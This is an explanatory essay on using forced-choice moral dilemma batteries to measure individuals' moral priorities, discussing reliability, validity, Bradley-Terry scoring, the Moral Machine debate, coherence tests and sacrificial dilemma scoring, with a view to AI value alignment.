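# Measuring a Person's Moral Priorities with Forced-Choice Dilemmas: Reliability, Validity and Use in AI Alignment

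## What a dilemma battery claims to measure

A forced-choice moral dilemma is a short scenario in which a respondent must pick one of a few listed options, each of which sacrifices something of moral weight, such as a life, a promise or an equal chance. Researchers combine the answers to a set of dilemmas, called a scenario battery, into one or more scores. They treat the scores as facts about the respondent, such as how much weight she gives to saving the most lives compared with fairness, desert, loyalty or sticking to a rule. The method comes from moral psychology. It now also interests people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the intentions and values of the people they serve, because a score looks like something a developer could build into a machine.

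In a typical item, a hospital has one kidney and two patients who match it. Patient A is 30 and has waited one year. Patient B is 60 and has waited six. Whoever misses out will probably die. Ruth, a hypothetical respondent, picks Patient A.

### From one kidney to a target

Ruth's pick is a very small piece of evidence. It is evidence only if she read the item and meant her answer, and she may have just taken the first option on the screen. Even if she meant her answer, she may want to save the most years of life, or she may believe that younger patients do better in surgery.

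A score is supposed to deal with this by pooling answers across items. If Ruth answers forty items in which age, waiting time and position on the screen vary separately, a researcher can work out how often she chooses the patient with more years to live. Pooling makes sense only if the items draw on the same consideration, so that choices on different items are interchangeable.

Next the researcher calls the score "priority to life-years" and treats it as a lasting attribute of Ruth. This is justified only if high scorers differ from low scorers in that priority, and not mainly in reading speed or in their beliefs about surgery. Prediction also requires the attribute to carry over to cases outside the battery, such as ventilators, flu vaccines, or kidney patients with a complication that none of the items included.

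The last step is to make the score a target, so that a system allocates kidneys as Ruth would. Data about Ruth cannot justify this alone, because someone still has to say why her priorities should govern. Messick (1979) drew the same distinction in *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment*. He argued that psychometric evidence can answer the scientific question of whether a test measures what its users take it to measure, but that whether to use the test for a given purpose is an ethical question that depends on the social consequences.

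Some uses need only part of the chain. A health ministry studying public opinion needs a good estimate of the population average. A psychologist who wants to know whether high-scoring and low-scoring nurses behave differently needs a battery that ranks individuals well. A system that acts on Ruth's behalf has to predict her next choice, which is much harder. A battery can estimate the average accurately and still fail completely to predict Ruth's choices.

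### Where the method comes from

Modern dilemma testing starts with Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who interviewed people about moral dilemmas. In the best known, Heinz's wife is dying of cancer, and he can get the drug she needs only by stealing it. Kohlberg asked people to solve each dilemma and explain their choice, and scorers then classified the explanation by stage of moral development. He considered this scoring "relatively error-free".

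James Rest, who first published the Defining Issues Test in 1974, doubted that people could accurately explain their own moral reasoning. In *DIT2*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) compared what participants had said in different interview studies. Kohlberg's participants talked like the philosopher John Rawls, while those of his critic Carol Gilligan talked like gender feminists. A third team's participants said they did not deliberate about their moral actions. Rest and his colleagues concluded that people have poor access to their own reasoning and tend to repeat what they have picked up from current theory. Moral judgement may work like grammar, in that a three-year-old follows grammatical rules she cannot state.

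The Defining Issues Test requires a respondent to recognize important considerations instead of explaining her reasoning. She reads a paragraph-length dilemma, then rates and ranks twelve short considerations by importance. The classic score is the percentage of her preferences that go to "postconventional" considerations, which appeal to principles for judging laws and institutions themselves. The score doesn't depend on which action she favors, so two people who disagree about whether Heinz should steal can get the same score.

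Later instruments mostly dropped the considerations and kept the choice. Psychologists turned the philosophers' trolley cases, in which one can kill one person to save several, into test items, and the Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected millions of picks about whom a driverless car should spare. Computer scientists came to forced choices through preference elicitation, which means learning what someone wants or values by asking questions or observing choices. *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking* (Carenini and Poole, 2002) drew lessons for this work from the psychology of decision, and some researchers now fit models to pairwise choices between kidney patients like Ruth's. Picks need no trained scorer, so researchers can collect them in large numbers. But they must then infer the reasons behind the picks, which Kohlberg and Rest both considered the interesting part,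 from the pattern of answers, if they can.

### Reliability, and the ceiling it sets

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores between people that is not measurement error. The usual model treats each observed score as a true score plus an error uncorrelated with it, so reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores. Researchers estimate it from the agreement among a test's items, usually with Cronbach's alpha, or from the correlation between people's scores at two sittings. Rest and colleagues reported reliabilities in the upper .70s to low .80s for the Defining Issues Test by either method.

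Error weakens every correlation a score can have with anything else. Independent errors leave the covariance of two measures alone but inflate the spread of each, and a correlation is covariance divided by spread. Hence the attenuation formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Suppose a kidney battery has a reliability of .66 and a record of doctors' actual allocation decisions has a reliability of .50. The product is .33, and its square root is about .57. Even if the true scores correlated perfectly, the observed correlation would exceed about .57 only through sampling error. If the true correlation were .50, the observed one would be about .29, and a hasty reader would conclude that dilemma answers have little to do with conduct.

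The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate how strongly two measures would correlate if both were perfectly reliable. The original Defining Issues Test correlated .48 with a questionnaire about civil-liberties controversies, such as free speech and the rights of the accused. If the reliabilities are about .80 and .93, the ceiling is .86, and dividing .48 by .86 gives a corrected correlation of .56. Such corrections are somewhat suspect because they assume that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. Two batteries that share a format can share a bias, which raises the observed correlation instead of lowering it. The corrected figure also describes perfect instruments, which don't exist, so anyone predicting what a particular doctor will do has to rely on the uncorrected one.

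Measurement errors nearly cancel in the average of a thousand respondents, but they make a single person's score imprecise. If a battery has a reliability of .66 and its errors follow a bell curve, a respondent whose true score is exactly average will score between about the 13th and 87th percentiles in 95 sittings out of 100.

### Construct validity

A score can be reliable without measuring what it is supposed to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the attribute it is named after. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the idea its standard form, for attributes that have no gold standard. Researchers can check a multiple-choice spelling test against dictation, but they have no comparable check for "priority to life-years". Doctors' real decisions can't serve as one, because they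 also depend on hospital rules and on which patients happen to turn up.

Cronbach and Meehl's solution was to define an attribute by its place in a set of laws, the "nomological network", some of which must concern observable things. A theory of life-year priority might predict that people who have more of it favour the young in both vaccine queues and kidney allocation, and that they do not have larger vocabularies. Any of these predictions could prove false. If the results fit, the researcher can keep believing that the test measures the attribute, though Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct is only adopted, "never demonstrated to be 'correct.'" They also saw that people who do not accept the theory need not accept the validation. If one reader takes fairness to mean equal chances and another takes it to mean giving priority to whoever has waited longest, the second may conclude that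 the test measures something else from the same evidence that satisfies the first.

The evidence comes in several kinds, and the Defining Issues Test supplies a moral example of each.

- Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same or a closely related attribute. Scores on the test correlate in the .60s with measures of how well people comprehend moral arguments.
- Discriminant evidence is separation from attributes the test is not supposed to measure. An obvious suspicion is that the test merely picks out liberals. Yet after Rest and colleagues controlled for political conservatism and religious fundamentalism, the correlation with civil-liberties opinions was still .40 for the original test and .51 for the 1999 revision.
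- Predictive evidence is success in forecasting something outside the test. One review that they cite found statistically significant links with 32 of 47 measures of helpful behaviour and professional decision making.

This record is respectable by the standards of the field, and most dilemma batteries have nothing comparable. The predictive evidence is the weakest part, because a count of significant results doesn't show how large the links are. Cronbach and Meehl had warned that rejecting the null hypothesis is not enough, and they wanted upper and lower bounds on how much of a test's variance reflects the construct. In their example, a supposed test of creativity correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, which has nothing to do with creativity as defined, so at least 16 per cent of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant. It correlates .60 with a laboratory problem that does call for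 creativity, so tentatively at least 36 per cent is relevant. The relevant share therefore lies somewhere between 36 and 84 per cent. That range is wide, but it fits the later view of Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, that validity is "a matter of degree, not all or none".

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, think this whole tradition relies on the wrong evidence. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations with other attributes are then irrelevant, and validation should study how the attribute produces the answer. In Ruth's case, we would need to explain what happens between her reading the item and picking patient A, and where in that process a priority for life-years affects her choice.

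A weighted sum will fit almost any sensible pattern of choices, so a good fit is poor evidence that the weights exist in anyone's head. *The Experienced Utility of Expected Utility Approaches*, a review of decision research for the US Department of Defense, describes two decades of studies of expert judges, including radiologists sorting X-rays and counsellors deciding which suicidal callers are serious. The judges insisted that they used complicated strategies, but simple weighted sums of the cues reproduced their decisions very well. Under very general conditions, so did sums in which every cue had the same weight. A developer who only wants to forecast Ruth's picks may not care whether the weights exist in her head, but one who wants to say that a system shares her values should, because the weights may only summarise how she answered forty items.

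Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a model of differences between people can support causal claims about those differences without supporting causal claims about any individual. A battery might show that life-year priority explains why some respondents favour young patients more than others do, but it would not follow that the priority drives Ruth's answers from one item to the next. To claim that, a researcher has to model what goes on within a person, which requires many answers from that person.

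### What if there is no stored priority?

All of this assumes that Ruth has a priority to report. *Knowing What You Want* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1980) called this assumption an article of faith among students of value and choice, who believe that people hold reasonably well-defined opinions and that careful questions draw them out without altering them. The same psychologists developed the alternative view that people cannot know what they want in all possible situations and must construct specific preferences from more basic values (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012, *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*).

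The main evidence comes from experiments that ask for the same preference in two ways that should be equivalent. Slovic reviews them in *The Construction of Preference*, and one comes close to a moral dilemma. Respondents compared two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When they had to choose, 67 per cent took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally attractive. The experimenters inferred from these answers which programme each person would have chosen, and only 4 per cent of the inferred choices went to the one that saved more lives. Slovic and his colleagues' explanation was that people who have to choose look for a good reason, and saving more lives is an excellent one, whereas people who fill in a number have to trade one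 quantity against another.

Researchers using a forced-choice battery would therefore have concluded that the public puts lives first, while those using a matching task would have concluded that it is thrifty. Averaging over more respondents would not close this gap. Economists tried for years to eliminate similar reversals in choices between gambles by using real money and tighter controls, but they mostly failed. The reversals did disappear in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Those conditions are hard to reproduce in a dilemma battery, because a respondent allocating an imaginary kidney gets no feedback and faces no penalty.

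If Ruth has a stored priority, her answers should agree across wordings and response formats apart from random error, and adding items should measure that priority more precisely. If she constructs her answers, changing the format should shift them in a consistent direction, and adding items in the same format will only measure the format's effect more precisely. An experiment can therefore help distinguish the two views by keeping the moral facts fixed and varying the wording or response format. If she gives the same answers to the same items a month later, that fits both views, because she may construct the same preference twice from the same cues. Cronbach and Meehl noted that whether stable scores support or undermine an interpretation depends on the theory of the attribute.

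The most plausible position is probably a middle one, in which people construct particular choices from more stable core values. Even *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* describes people as building on "more basic values", and *Unstable values in lifesaving decisions* (2011) notes that psychologists often see core values as relatively stable even where choices shift with presentation. If so, a change of wording could alter Ruth's answer about this particular kidney without altering her rank among other respondents. The dispute is also partly about what "constructed" means. If it only means sensitive to context, then according to *Values and preferences*, a later review, preferences are always constructed, because context influences nearly every aspect of choice.

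The difference matters in practice to anyone building a system. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) compare measurement under the constructive view to architecture rather than archaeology, because it builds a set of values instead of uncovering one. They add that the right procedure depends on whether the purpose is design or prediction. A researcher who wants to predict what Ruth will do on a night shift should question her under night-shift conditions, hurried and without advice. A researcher who wants a considered standard for a system to follow should give her time, arguments and several ways of looking at the problem. The two procedures may well give Ruth different scores, and neither score would be a measurement error.

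## How forced choices become a score, and what the format hides

Ruth's forty answers are a list of As and Bs. To estimate her weights from that list, a researcher needs a model of how weights lead to picks. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In this model, each option gets a score, and the odds of picking one option over another depend only on the difference between their scores.

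### From picks to weights

For kidney patients, the score is usually a weighted sum of features. Suppose Ruth gives a weight of 0.1 to each year of life that a transplant would add and 0.5 to each dependent, such as a young child:

score = 0.1 × life-years gained + 0.5 × number of dependents

Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependents, which makes a score of 2.0. Patient B would gain only 10 years but has two dependents, which makes 1.0 + 1.0, also 2.0. The model turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

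probability of picking A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Here e is about 2.718. The difference is zero, so the probability that Ruth picks A is one half. If patient B had a third dependent, B's score would rise to 2.5, the difference would become −0.5, and the probability of picking A would fall to about .38. Five more life-years for B would have the same effect, because one dependent counts as much to Ruth as 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 life-years.

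In a real study, the researcher knows the picks and has to find the weights. A computer tries many sets of weights and calculates how probable each set makes Ruth's picks. If she picked B in the second pair, the weights above give that pick a probability of .62, while a set with no weight on dependents gives it .27. For each set, the computer multiplies the probabilities of her picks across all forty items, and it keeps the set with the largest product.

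This procedure fails when a respondent is perfectly consistent. If Ruth always picks the patient with more life-years to gain, every increase in the weight on life-years makes all her picks more probable, so the search never reaches a best value. Researchers can give it one by penalising large weights, but then the estimated weight depends partly on the penalty they chose.

### Strength or consistency?

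The trouble with the consistent respondent comes from a general feature of the model. One way to derive the formula is to suppose that Ruth's impression of each patient is the patient's score plus some random noise, and that she picks whichever patient seems better at that moment. If b stands for the amount of noise, the formula becomes:

probability of picking A = 1 / (1 + e^−(difference in scores / b))

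Her picks depend only on the ratio of the weights to b. Software usually sets b to 1 for everyone, so any difference in noise between people appears as a difference in their weights.

A second respondent, Sam, has fitted weights half the size of Ruth's, at 0.05 per life-year and 0.25 per dependent. In the pair where patient B has three dependents, Sam's scores for the two patients are 1.0 and 1.25, so he picks B with a probability of .56, compared with Ruth's .62. Sam may care half as much as Ruth about both features, or he may have exactly her weights and twice her noise. Both descriptions give the same probabilities for every pair, so adding more items would not show which is correct.

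Ruth's and Sam's weights have the same ratio, since both trade one dependent for five life-years. A researcher can therefore say that they make the same trade-off, but not that Ruth gives life-years a higher priority. Ranking people by their raw weights partly ranks them by how consistently they answer, so a group that hurried through the survey will look as if it cares less about everything.

Repeating the items doesn't separate strength from noise either, because agreement between repeats depends on the same ratio of weight to noise. But it does help detect a different problem, which is that the model treats anything a weighted sum can't reproduce as noise, including a rule Ruth follows faithfully. If she gives the same answer every time to an item the model keeps getting wrong, the model is missing something about her.

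### Comparing one person with another

Rescaling each person's weights so that they add up to 1 removes the effect of noise, which stretches or shrinks all the weights together. But it also makes the scores ipsative, meaning that each one is relative to the same person's other scores.

Many batteries produce ipsative scores because they count picks. For example, a battery might have thirty dilemmas that set lives saved, fairness and loyalty against each other in pairs, with one point for the value behind each pick. Ruth, who cares a lot about all three, gets 15 points for lives, 10 for fairness and 5 for loyalty. Sam doesn't care much about any of them but ranks them in the same order, so he could easily get the same scores. Omar gets only 10 for lives, but he may still care about lives more than Ruth does if he cares about fairness even more.

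The fixed total also creates negative correlations between scores, even when the values themselves are unrelated. Everyone's points add up to 30, so a person who gains a point on one value must lose it on another. If the three scores vary equally between people, their average correlation has to be −.5, and in general −1/(k − 1) for k values. A finding that people devoted to saving lives tend to be disloyal might therefore result only from the scoring. The same constraint affects correlations with outside measures, so if the score for lives goes up with charitable giving, at least one of the other scores must go down with it.

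This matters a great deal for ranking Ruth against Omar, but not for predicting whether Ruth will put lives before fairness in her next dilemma, because that choice depends only on her relative priorities.

Thurstonian item-response models are meant to recover the missing comparison. They build on the American psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 proposal that each option arouses a reaction whose strength varies from moment to moment, and that people pick the option that arouses the stronger reaction. Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares developed a version for forced-choice questionnaires in 2011. It gives each option a loading, a number for how much the option's appeal depends on the attribute it is meant to measure.

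Differences between loadings make it possible to estimate each priority separately. Let L and F be Ruth's priorities for lives and fairness, measured in standard deviations from the population average. In some dilemmas both options have a loading of 1, so her picks depend on L − F. In others the unfairness is slight and has a loading of only 0.3, so her picks depend on L − 0.3F. If her answers give estimates of 0.5 for L − F and 1.2 for L − 0.3F, then F is 1.0 and L is 1.5. Ruth is well above average on both, which counting her picks could not have shown.

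If all the loadings were equal, the two kinds of item would supply the same equation twice, so batteries with nearly equal loadings yield very imprecise estimates. The model also assumes that an option has the same loading for every respondent, and in its usual form it treats noise as a property of the items. A careless respondent's scores therefore still move towards the average, and weak priorities remain hard to distinguish from inconsistent answers.

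### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of forced moral choices avoids some of these problems because it was designed mainly to produce averages. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each session on the website presented thirteen scenarios in which a driverless car's brakes had failed. One group would die if the car stayed on course and another if it swerved, and users clicked on the outcome they preferred. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally.

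For each factor, the researchers estimated an average marginal component effect. This is the probability of sparing characters with one attribute minus the probability of sparing characters with the opposite one, averaged over everything else that varied. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists effects of .58 for humans over pets, .51 for more lives over fewer and .49 for the young over the old. The effect was .35 both for lawful pedestrians and for people of high status. The remaining effects were much smaller, at .16 for the fit, .12 for women, .10 for pedestrians over passengers and .06 for staying on course.

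These are precise estimates of an average over the site's users, who were volunteers and not a sample of the world's population. They give very little information about any one user. When a scenario sets the young against the old, an effect of .49 means that users spared the young about three times in four. That could happen if every user favored the young to the same degree, or if about half always spared the young and the rest ignored age. Thirteen picks are also far too few to estimate nine weights reliably for one person.

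Comparing the averages of demographic groups does not show how much individuals differ, because two groups can have nearly the same average while the people inside each group disagree sharply. Awad and colleagues compared demographic groups among the 492,921 users who filled in a survey. They found that age, education, gender, income, politics and religion made little difference to preferences, and that none of them reversed the direction of a preference. They concluded that individual variation was not essential information for policymakers.

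Countries differed in ways that make sense, which is decent evidence that the averages reflect something besides the website. The preference for the young was weaker in collectivistic cultures, which emphasise respect for older people. Users' choices also tended to differ more from American ones in countries further from the United States on a survey-based measure of cultural distance, with a correlation of .49.

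### The option that was missing

The Moral Machine gave respondents no way to refuse to discriminate. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this was why the public appeared to want cars that prefer women to men and executives to the homeless. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how driverless cars should be programmed, with a separate question for each factor. About half the questionnaires offered two options, such as killing children to save elderly people or the reverse. The others added a third option, which was to treat the lives of both groups equally.

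When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7 per cent wanted the car to save women, but when equal treatment was a third option, 97.9 per cent chose it. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair take the figures on age from the study's supplementary tables: 96.1 per cent chose children over the elderly when forced to choose, but 77.3 per cent preferred equal treatment when it was offered. The number of lives was the only factor on which most people, 60 per cent, still wanted the car to favour one group.

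Bigman and Gray's two-option results match the Moral Machine's in the direction of the preferences but not in their size, although they describe the match as close. The Moral Machine's effect of .12 for gender means that its users spared women about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 87.7 per cent in Bigman and Gray's study. The most likely explanation is that Bigman and Gray's question put nothing else at stake, so a preference too weak to outweigh almost any other consideration could still decide nearly every answer.

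In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, published in the same journal, the original team (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. One could describe the same policy as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had anticipated the problem. In their second study, with 843 Americans, the third option had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender, fitness and status, but its share fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. On lawfulness, 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare the law-abiding.

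Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from a page of nine sliders, one for each factor, which users could open after the thirteen accidents. Setting a slider to its midpoint gave both sides equal importance. Among the 585,531 users who adjusted at least one slider, the preferences for humans, more lives, the young and the lawful remained strong. For gender, fitness, staying on course and pedestrians over passengers, the most common position was the midpoint. The sliders clearly differed from the choices only on status, where users had favoured high-status characters in the accidents but asked for equal treatment on the slider.

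The sliders are weaker evidence than they appear. Each one started at an estimate of the user's preference based on the accidents she had just judged, so a user who wanted equality often had to move it away from what her own choices had implied. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suspect that people were reluctant to contradict their earlier decisions. According to the reply, users who thought cars should ignore age could also have ignored it in their own choices, and the effect of age would have vanished if millions had done so. But it would have vanished only if nearly everyone had done so. An effect of .49 is consistent with about a million such users.

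On most factors, the two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Whenever people could choose equal treatment of men and women, that was their most common answer, and every method found a preference for saving the larger number. The forced choice was most misleading about status. Awad and colleagues more or less concede this, suggesting that the choices revealed an implicit bias that users would not want a car to act on. Age is the factor on which people's answers do depend on how the question is asked.

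### What would equal treatment mean?

A car that has to hit one of two people cannot treat them equally by sparing both. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality in the philosopher Bernard Gert's sense, which means that certain considerations, here the victims' personal characteristics, must not influence the decision. Impartiality excludes some reasons for a decision but doesn't settle what the car should do. That takes a further rule, and several are compatible with impartiality. The car could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim.

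These rules can lead to very different outcomes. If staying on course kills three people and swerving kills one, choosing at random gives the three no better chance of surviving than the one. If staying on course kills a mother and her child but swerving either way would save one of them, a car programmed never to swerve, for the sake of impartiality, kills both.

The researchers gave 102 people three dilemmas, about age, gender and social status, and presented each one three times with a different impartial rule as the third option. Participants chose the impartial option 76 per cent of the time when the rule was to stay on course, 67 per cent when it was to choose at random and 61 per cent when it was to alternate. Their choices depended more on the kind of victim than on the rule. They chose an impartial option 90 per cent of the time for gender and 74 per cent for status, but only 41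 per cent for age, where most preferred to save the child.

The table sets these results beside those of Bigman and Gray. The last three columns give the percentage who declined to favour either side.

| Factor | Two options only | "Treat equally" | Decide without considering personal features | A specific impartial rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 96.1% save the young | 77.3% | 61.1% | 41.2% |
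| Gender | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Number of lives | 99.6% save more | 39.7% | 17.9% | not asked |

The samples differ, and the one behind the last column is small, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain. Still, support for impartiality between young and old falls by almost half as the third option becomes more explicit about what the car will do, while support for impartiality between men and women barely changes. A researcher could report the gender result as a public preference without worrying much about wording, but would need to report the age result with its wording. Researchers who use trolley-style batteries face a similar choice about whether to let people opt out.

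### Rules that a weighted sum misses

The scoring also assumes that people add up weighted features, and adding an option does not address that. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, checked this assumption by interviewing 20 members of the American public, who thought aloud while imagining that they served on a hospital committee writing rules for allocating kidneys. Each participant discussed which features of a patient should count, then chose between patients in three pairs. Two of the pairs came from earlier work by Boerstler and colleagues, in which many people had changed their answers when they saw the pairs again.

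Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or transformed a feature in some other way. Some ignored differences they considered small, such as two years on the waiting list. Others had heard from the interviewer that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and counted waiting time only once it reached that range. Three considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One of them explained that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether there is one child or two.

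A model with a weight per dependent makes systematic errors about such a person. Suppose that having any dependents is worth 1.0 to her and that further dependents add nothing. If two patients are otherwise identical, she has a .73 probability of picking one with a single dependent over one with none, but she is indifferent between one with three dependents and one with a single dependent. With Ruth's weight of 0.5 per dependent, the model predicts .62 for the first pair and .73 for the second, so it predicts a stronger preference in the pair where she is indifferent.

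Features also affected each other's importance. Two participants said that dependents mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar. One put life-years first and looked at dependents "only if the first factor is close". That sounds like a perfectly sensible rule, but it can defeat any scoring system. Suppose "close" means a difference of less than five years, and take three patients:

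- Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependents.
- Patient B would gain 16 years and has one dependent.
- Patient C would gain 12 years and has two dependents.

The respondent chooses B over A because their life-years are close and B has a dependent, and chooses C over B for the same reason. But the respondent chooses A over C, because they differ by eight life-years, which is not close. No set of scores can put B above A, C above B and A above C, so a Bradley-Terry model has to treat at least one of these choices as noise.

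Some participants also worked out their views during the interview. Four changed their minds about whether a factor mattered. One of them had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant should not count, but later used them as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgements. A forced-choice survey records hesitant and confident choices in the same way, and some AI researchers try to recover the lost information by modelling indecision.

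Interviews with twenty people, who each judged three pairs, are too few to show how much accuracy a weighted sum loses. Keswani and colleagues also relied on what people said about their own reasoning, which James Rest had good reason to distrust. Weighted sums reproduced the radiologists' decisions, whatever strategies the radiologists described. Some interviewees did assign points to patients, and many chose priority weights as the best description of their method, although they could say only which weights were larger, not how large. The interviews are better evidence against the claim that the weights describe how Ruth thinks than against using them to predict her picks.

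### Are the trade-offs coherent?

Economists can test whether any stable ranking could explain a person's choices, without assuming that the ranking is a weighted sum. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to a moral dilemma with 1,745 American adults. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of AI advisors in military decisions, notes that the usual format often reduces moral conflict to a yes or a no. The 2022 study's design removed that restriction too.

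In the dilemma, country A is certain to win a war against country B. A can bomb B's civilians to make B surrender sooner, which would save soldiers on both sides. In one version, 6 million soldiers die if A does not bomb, and almost none die if it kills 4 million civilians. Participants chose the outcome that felt morally right, which could be either extreme or something in between. They judged 21 versions, in which the number of soldiers saved for each civilian killed ranged from 1.17 to 7.

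The test uses the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Roughly, a person's choices must be consistent with always picking the best available option according to one fixed ranking, in which saving more of either group is better. In a made-up example, a participant can save either 1 million civilians and 3 million soldiers, or no civilians and 6 million soldiers. She picks the first option. The options then change to 1 million civilians and 4 million soldiers, or no civilians and 5 million soldiers, and she picks the second. She fails the test because no such ranking can explain why she switched to the second option when the first had improved and the second had become worse.

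Over 21 versions, a participant could commit up to 152 violations. Simulated participants who chose at random had a median of 61. In a tougher comparison, simulated participants responded to the number of soldiers saved per civilian as real people did on average, but otherwise chose at random. Their median was 45. The real participants had a median of zero, and 71 per cent of those in the baseline condition committed no violations.

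A person who always spares every civilian passes the test trivially, so the participants who chose compromises are more interesting. They made up 71 per cent of the sample and took an intermediate option 58 per cent of the time when one was available. In the baseline condition, 59 per cent of them committed no violations, whereas simulated participants who were perfectly coherent apart from one random slip committed none only 39 per cent of the time. A two-option dilemma would have forced all these people to choose an extreme and hidden the compromise that many of them thought was right.

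Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind has an unconscious system for weighing moral values, and that neither deliberate reasoning nor any inflexible rule could produce such coherent compromises. The claim about rules seems too strong. Someone who always spared half the civilians and saved half the soldiers would also pass the coherence test, apart from rounding, because ranking outcomes by the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved would lead to the same choices. Most participants probably did not follow this rule, since on average they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But passing the test shows only that a ranking could describe the choices, not that the mind computes one.

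The psychologist Joshua Greene objected that his dual-process theory, which explains moral dilemmas as a conflict between emotional alarm and reasoning, does not deny that people can compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that the existence of compromises was not the main point, and that no version of his theory explains why the compromises were so consistent with each other.

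The war dilemma is an easier case for a scoring model than the kidney interviews because it involves only two quantities, both counted in lives, and states the exchange rate between them. Participants in the interviews had to compare six features with no common unit, which may be when people are most likely to fall back on thresholds and rules of thumb. It would be useful to run the same test on kidney choices, with enough pairs per person to detect cycles like the one above.

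Even in the war dilemma, the coherent ranking depended on the circumstances. Everyone judged the 21 versions twice, once with unwilling civilians and conscripted soldiers and once with either civilians who supported the war or soldiers who had volunteered. Between the two sets, 78 per cent of participants changed their judgements, and most of those who did remained highly coherent within each set. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a formula to the average answers to estimate the weight on civilians, where .5 means that civilians and soldiers count equally. The weight was .61 when both groups were unwilling, .49 when the civilians supported the war and .80 when the soldiers were volunteers. Consent is morally relevant and the answers moved in the expected direction, so these shifts are not framing effects. But they mean that no single number describes even the average participant's "priority to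 civilians". A system that had learned .61 from the conscripts would sacrifice too many civilians, by the participants' own standards, to save an army of volunteers.

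## What answers to sacrificial dilemmas measure

Most research on conflicts like the one in the war dilemma uses sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether to harm one person or a few to save more people. In these studies, researchers treat the answers as a measure of how "utilitarian" someone is, but psychologists disagree about whether that label is accurate.

### The trolley problem

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In Philippa Foot's switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Both cases trade one life for five, but people are much less willing to push the stranger than to pull the switch. *The mismeasure of morals* (Bartels and Pizarro, 2011) cites an estimate that as many as 90 per cent of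 people refuse to push.

Researchers usually score accepting the sacrifice as a "utilitarian" answer, after the theory that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. They score refusing as a "deontological" answer, after theories in which duties and rights limit what we may do for the sake of a good result. Each person answers a set of these dilemmas, and her score is the proportion of sacrifices she accepts or her average rating of them.

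These labels don't necessarily fit the people who give the answers, because people can give the same answer for different reasons. Ruth, Sam and Omar, for example, could all agree to push the stranger. Ruth wants as many people as possible to live. Sam has no special concern for the five, but the thought of killing a stranger doesn't bother him much. Omar hates standing by in an emergency and might push somebody even if it did little good. Refusals are just as ambiguous, since a person may refuse because she thinks killing is wrong or because she would rather not intervene in anything.

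### Who accepts the sacrifice?

Bartels and Pizarro gave 208 undergraduates 14 dilemmas like the footbridge case. The students also filled in questionnaires on psychopathy (low empathy, callousness and thrill-seeking), Machiavellianism (cynicism and a readiness to manipulate people) and the feeling that life has no meaning. Those who preferred the utilitarian options tended to score higher on all three, with correlations of .38, .35 and .21. The correlations remained when the researchers controlled for gender and for the tendency to give socially approved answers.

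A correlation of .38 means that psychopathy scores account for about 14 per cent of the variation in these students' preferences. Several earlier studies of psychiatric patients and criminal offenders had found no reliable link. Bartels and Pizarro suggest that such people have a strong motive to seem normal. They also cite evidence that people with larger working memories and a more deliberative style accept more sacrifices. They conclude that people can reach the same answer in at least two ways, through careful reasoning or through a weak aversion to causing death, and that the dilemma score does not distinguish between them.

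That leaves open how much a concern for the greater good contributes. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) tested this directly in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*. In their second study, 283 Americans judged eight dilemmas and then answered questions that a utilitarian should answer differently from other people, such as how close they felt to people all over the world and how much of an unexpected $100 bonus they would give anonymously to a charity for people in developing countries.

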